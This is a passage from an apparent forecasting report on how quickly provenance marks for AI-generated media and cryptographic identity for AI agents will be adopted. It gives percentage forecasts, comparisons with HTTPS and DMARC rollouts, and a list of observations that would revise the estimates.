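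### If a platform penalised unmarked media

A platform could check for marks on its users' behalf and treat a missing mark as a warning. Goedecke argues that marking only AI images is pointless, because anyone can remove the mark and pass the picture off as a photograph. If platforms demoted unmarked pictures, removing the mark would no longer help.

Such a rule would affect many honest people. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 pictures, of which 800 are photographs and 200 are AI-made, and that 28% of the AI images are unmarked, in line with the author's 2030 median. If cameras had signed 30% of the photographs, the rule would flag 56 AI images and 560 genuine photographs. If cameras had signed 90%, it would flag the same 56 AI images but only 80 photographs. Most photos come from phones that people already own, so the share of photographs that are signed will rise more slowly than sales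 of new phones suggest. A platform could start with a mild label, but a label on most photographs wouldn't tell viewers much.

The author puts the chance of such a rule at 35%. It would count if a social platform with over a billion monthly users demoted or labeled media that lacks a valid record, for most uploads in the US or the EU, by the end of 2032, almost eleven years after C2PA's first full standard. Two of the five older standards that have existed for at least that long, signed programs and two-factor login, had a serious enforcer within eleven years. That suggests about 40%, which the author lowers slightly because so many honest photographs will still be unsigned.

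These are the author's forecasts for the end of 2035 in each case:

| Share | With such a platform | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Major generators' output with a mark | 95% (80–99%) | 90% (60–98%) |
| All AI-made media with a mark | 80% (50–93%) | 71% (38–90%) |
| New phones and cameras that sign by default | 88% (65–98%) | 68% (30–92%) |
| Marked posts whose record survives and is visible | 85% (55–95%) | 54% (20–85%) |
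| People who check in a given month | 4% (1–18%) | 2% (0.4–12%) |

The gap is widest for records that survive on platforms, since a platform that penalises missing records has to read them. It is narrow for the big generators because the law already requires them to mark their output. The platform's penalty would not cause all of the gap, because a platform would be more likely to act if most photographs already had a signature, just as Chrome acted against HTTP after most pages were loading over HTTPS.

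Bulk mailers did the minimum needed to meet Gmail's rules, and fraudsters would look for a similarly easy way to pass a provenance check. For example, they could display an AI image on a screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its photos. Katz says Sony's cameras can record depth, which shows whether the scene was flat, but most phones would need something similar before a platform could rely on their signatures.

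### How other forecasts compare

Numerical forecasts of provenance adoption are rare, and the few that exist cover narrower questions. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, or Twitter enable digital provenance* (2023), 148 forecasters estimated the chance that any of those platforms would let users view provenance data by the end of 2023. Their final forecast was 3%, and none of the platforms did. But by the end of 2024, YouTube and Meta were using hidden marks to apply some labels, so 3% would have been too low for a deadline a year or two later.

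The RAND Forecasting Initiative also asked whether the New York Times, the BBC or the Canadian broadcaster CBC would announce by May 2024 that it would publish photos or videos only if they carried provenance data, even if the rule covered just one section. The 187 forecasters put the chance at 4%, and no such announcement came. Two years later, news sites were still far from such a rule, judging by IPTC's figure of 0.22%. The results of the two questions fit the pattern of the older standards, in which displaying a proof comes years before requiring one.

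Mantic's *Will photo/video "AI detection" meaningfully exist in December 2028?* reproduces a question from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Traders put the chance at 31%. Under the original wording, detecting more than half of fully AI-generated photos and videos would be enough for a yes. The author's forecast that 69% will have a mark in 2028 suggests a much higher chance than the traders gave. But the question's creator later proposed a stricter test, whether people could tell which of the first 20 items in a social media feed were real. Passing that test would depend on platforms as well as generators, and on ordinary photographs having signatures too. The author would put the chance of that below 31%.

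## How fast agent identity could spread

Far fewer companies have to act to identify agents than to mark AI-made media. HUMAN, the bot-protection company, found that Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the AI agent requests that reached its customers in October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*. But thousands of separate website owners decide whether to demand proof from those agents. The author therefore forecasts four shares separately:

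1. Signing: of the requests that the ten largest operators' agents send on behalf of users, the share with a signature that a website can check.
2. Checking: of the 10,000 most popular sites, the share that test such signatures, either themselves or through a network provider such as Cloudflare.
3. Refusal: of the same sites, the share that block, challenge or slow down an agent that gives its name but offers no signature or other proof.
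4. Authority: of the purchases that agents complete, the share in which the merchant or bank receives proof of what the user allowed.

Every figure in this table is the author's estimate for the end of the year, except the 21%, which is a measurement from October 2026. Brackets show 80% ranges.

| Share | Closest older case | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | HTTPS page loads in Chrome | 25% | 60% (25–90%) | 75% (30–94%) | 80% (30–97%) |
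| Checking | Hosting companies' bulk switch to HTTPS | 45% | 60% (47–78%) | 70% (50–88%) | 80% (50–95%) |
| Refusal | Strict DMARC policies | 21% | 28% (17–48%) | 34% (17–62%) | 45% (17–80%) |
| Authority | Strict DMARC policies, then EU payment rules | 5% | 12% (3–40%) | 25% (6–72%) | 60% (12–92%) |

### A few companies can do most of the signing and checking

ChatGPT's cloud agent, which signs its requests, sent 15.9% of the agent traffic that HUMAN saw in October. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September, sent 59%. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that DataDome noticed Meta signing some of Muse's requests from about 12 October. DataDome gave no count beyond "a relatively small number". If Meta signs 15% of Muse's requests by the end of the year and traffic shares stay at October levels, signed requests from the two agents will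 make up about 25% of the agent traffic HUMAN sees.

If signing spread as fast as HTTPS did in Chrome, the share of requests that are signed would rise from 25% to 62% by the end of 2028 and 89% by the end of 2030. Meta alone could make it rise faster, since signing all of Muse's requests would have put October's share at about 75%.

The mix of agents can change just as quickly in the other direction. In May 2026, two AI browsers (Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas) and Anthropic's Chrome extension sent 86% of the agent requests that HUMAN saw, by PPC Land's figures. All three look like ordinary browsers to a website. If people go back to these agents, the signing share could fall sharply without any company changing its policy. That risk is why the author's range is so wide and the 2030 median is 75% instead of 89%.

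Many popular sites may already be able to check agents' signatures. Cloudflare and Akamai, which both check signatures for their customers, sit in front of 49% of the popular sites tested in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026). The author starts from 45% because some customers may not have the feature. If checking spread as fast as HTTPS did in Chrome, it would reach 80% of sites by the end of 2028. The author expects only 60%, because two companies account for the first half and the remaining sites use smaller networks or run their own servers.

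### Refusing agents costs customers

Chen and colleagues requested the same pages from about 4,700 popular sites as an ordinary browser and as ChatGPT-User, changing only the name. Of these sites, 21% refused ChatGPT-User. The researchers also imitated Anthropic's fetcher, then had the real one request 180 pages that sites had refused to give the imitation. The real fetcher, which uses IP addresses that Anthropic publishes, received 77% of them. Most of these sites evidently refuse agents that can't prove who they are, and a signature could provide the same proof for operators without their own IP addresses.

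For now, a small operator is worse off if its AI agent identifies itself honestly. When the researchers' software identified itself as Chrome instead of an AI agent, 61% of the refusals disappeared.

The share of popular domains with the strictest useful DMARC setting grew by about 2.5 points a year in 2025. If the share of sites that refuse grew at the same pace, it would rise from 21% to 26% in 2028, 31% in 2030 and 44% in 2035. The author's forecast is slightly higher because a network provider can change many sites at once. In the test, 27% of the sites behind Cloudflare refused ChatGPT-User. Cloudflare serves 36% of the most visited sites, so if it made refusal the default for all of them, the overall share would rise by about 26 points.

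Most owners are a long way from that. In June 2026 DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% stopped none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). Even among companies that pay DataDome for protection, only 54% had a policy on which agents to trust (DataDome, 2026, *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026*).

Accepting orders from unsigned agents can be sensible. Suppose a shop makes €10 on an honest order and loses €60 on a fraudulent one. Refusing unsigned agents makes financial sense only if more than one in seven of their orders is fraudulent. As honest operators start signing, the share of fraud among unsigned orders rises toward that threshold, so refusal will probably follow signing by some years.

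Proof of authority has further to spread. Only 1.9% of the agent requests that HUMAN saw in October reached a checkout, though the number of such requests had roughly doubled in a month. Nobody publishes the share of agent purchases that carry proof of the user's permission, so the author's 5% is a guess. Some purchases may never carry it, because the agent works inside the customer's own browser. For such cases, *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends limiting the action itself, for example with spending caps and a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible. Merchants who take that advice may feel less need for signed permissions.

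At the DMARC pace, authority would reach only 15% by 2030 and 28% by 2035. The forecasts are higher because payment companies can change the rules for everyone, as the EU did when it required two-factor checks on payments.

### Can AI do the work faster?

AI agents can now write and install the software that a new standard needs, so the older cases might be a poor guide. Cost and complexity held back all six families of standards, and most of that cost was skilled labour. A coding agent could probably set up HTTPS on a server in minutes, and it could read a company's DMARC reports and find the forgotten servers that send its mail.

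But some of the older standards, such as SPF and two-factor login, took very little work to adopt and still spread slowly. Even free, automatic certificates spread largely through hosting companies that chose them for their customers.

A rough calculation shows the limit on how much AI could speed up adoption. Suppose a shop needs twelve months to start refusing unsigned agents: three to build and install the check, and nine to get approval, see whom the rule would block and settle who is responsible for mistakes. If AI cuts the building work by 90%, the shop still needs 9.3 months, which is 22% less. To bring the total below five, AI would also have to halve the other nine months. It could shorten them somewhat, for instance by testing the rule for a few weeks without blocking anyone and estimating the lost sales. But it can't decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong ticket, or give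 a company a reason to sign its agent when identifying it as Chrome works well enough.

AI's help therefore matters most to small sites and independent developers, because Meta and OpenAI already have the engineers to add three headers to a request.

No published study seems to address whether AI shortens security migrations. The nearest evidence is about finding flaws. Cloudflare reports that AI scanners and AI-written code have made it harder to decide which bugs are real and which need fixing now. Finding flaws faster can therefore leave a longer queue of bugs to assess.

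Chrome's March 2027 deadline for replacing certificates that depend on P-256 keys will soon offer a limited test. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, estimates that the change affects about 23% of unexpired certificates, nearly all of them from three owners of certificate authorities, including Google. Hurst expects most sites to get a new certificate at an ordinary renewal without noticing. A smooth change would support the forecasts for signing and checking, which also depend on a few companies, but it would be weak evidence about AI. Sites whose owners install certificates by hand are more informative, because if they keep up with the automated sites, AI may be doing some of the owners' work.

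AI may also have caused the hurry. Hurst notes that US agencies had just announced that AI companies had found weaknesses affecting cryptography in use, though the agencies did not name an algorithm. The author has not adjusted the medians for AI, but allows for its effect in the upper ends of the ranges.

### What could bring an enforcer forward

Six of the older standards are at least six years old, and none had a serious enforcer within its first six years, leaving aside Apple's app store. From that record, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives a one in eight chance. The author estimates a 40% chance that agent identity will have a serious enforcer by the end of 2030, because the companies that could enforce it already run the checks. This would happen if a network provider that serves over a tenth of popular sites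 refused, by default, agents that haven't proved their identity, or if Visa or Mastercard required proof of authority for agents' purchases in the US or the EU.

The payment networks look like the best candidates to drive adoption of agent identity. They already register shopping agents, and they could make whichever side skipped the proof of identity pay for any fraud. Their influence may end at the checkout, though, as it did when they required HTTPS.

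Fraud losses would give them a reason to act. PPC Land reports that HUMAN found agents shopping for real customers behave in ways mechanically indistinguishable from automated attacks. On sites that DataDome protects, AI requests to login pages rose more than eightfold between January and June 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that Muse has been reaching sensitive online forms. None of these findings measures money lost, and a published loss figure would be much more persuasive.

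A public incident would matter most if it hit a company that controls access for many others, as the Shai-Hulud worm did at npm. An incident could also lead companies to ban agents instead of requiring signatures. Amazon obtained a court order in March 2026 that kept Perplexity's agents out of customers' password-protected accounts, and it now blocks Muse from its shop, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026).

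Governments could require signatures for using public services or selling to the state. Loosemore's diagram for services that agents approach includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but this is only advice. An order like the one on federal email would cover few sites, so it would mostly affect agent operators, who would want access to those sites.

### Rival schemes

Meta is testing Web Bot Auth. It is also working with Sierra, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others on an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026). Browser makers and Cloudflare are developing another protocol, meant to verify legitimate visits by both people and agents (Collins, *Keeping the internet authentic*, 2026). Walmart is also building its own service that lets agents shop without using the ordinary website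 and limits what they can buy and see (EconoTimes, *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls*, 2026).

Some of these schemes could work together, with one identifying the operator and another recording the user's permission. But schemes that do the same job in incompatible ways cause problems. Suppose operators divide evenly among three such schemes and each shop supports one. Each shop could then verify only a third of the agents that arrive, even though every agent signs and every shop checks signatures. If each shop supported two schemes, it could verify two-thirds. AI labels are already split among incompatible schemes.

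If agent identity splits into competing schemes, network providers can reduce the problem by supporting all of them on their customers' behalf. A split would therefore do less harm to checking who an agent is than to establishing what it is allowed to do, which requires merchants, banks and agents to agree on what a permission means. But reliance on network providers also gives rivals a reason to appear. Agent Community objects that Cloudflare's trusted list is centralised, and that agents have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic to stay on it.

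Rival AI companies were writing shared protocols for agents in November 2026 to prevent fragmentation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026). That month a new coalition also set out to take agent identity to the IETF, but *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its members are unnamed. The same article describes a Hashed User ID, which lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. If it spreads, website owners will risk less by blocking an abuser.

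### Observations that should change the forecasts

The author would revise the medians as follows:

| Observation | Change |
|---|---|
| Meta signs most of Muse's requests by mid-2027 | Signing in 2028: 60% to 75% |
| Cloudflare refuses unproven agents by default on existing customers' sites | Refusal in 2028: 28% to 45% |
| Visa or Mastercard makes the party without proof pay for fraud by agents | Authority in 2030: 25% to 60% |
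| The IETF publishes Web Bot Auth as a finished standard in 2027 | Checking in 2028: 60% to 65% |
| Agents that look like ordinary browsers again send most of the traffic HUMAN sees | Signing in 2028: 60% to 35% |
| A repeat of the October 2026 test a year later finds fewer refusals | Refusal in 2028: 28% to 20% |
| Large shops admit agents only through their own, incompatible gateways | Authority in 2030: 25% to 15% |
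| Chrome postpones the P-256 deadline because too many sites aren't ready | Chance of an enforcer by 2030: 40% to 30% |
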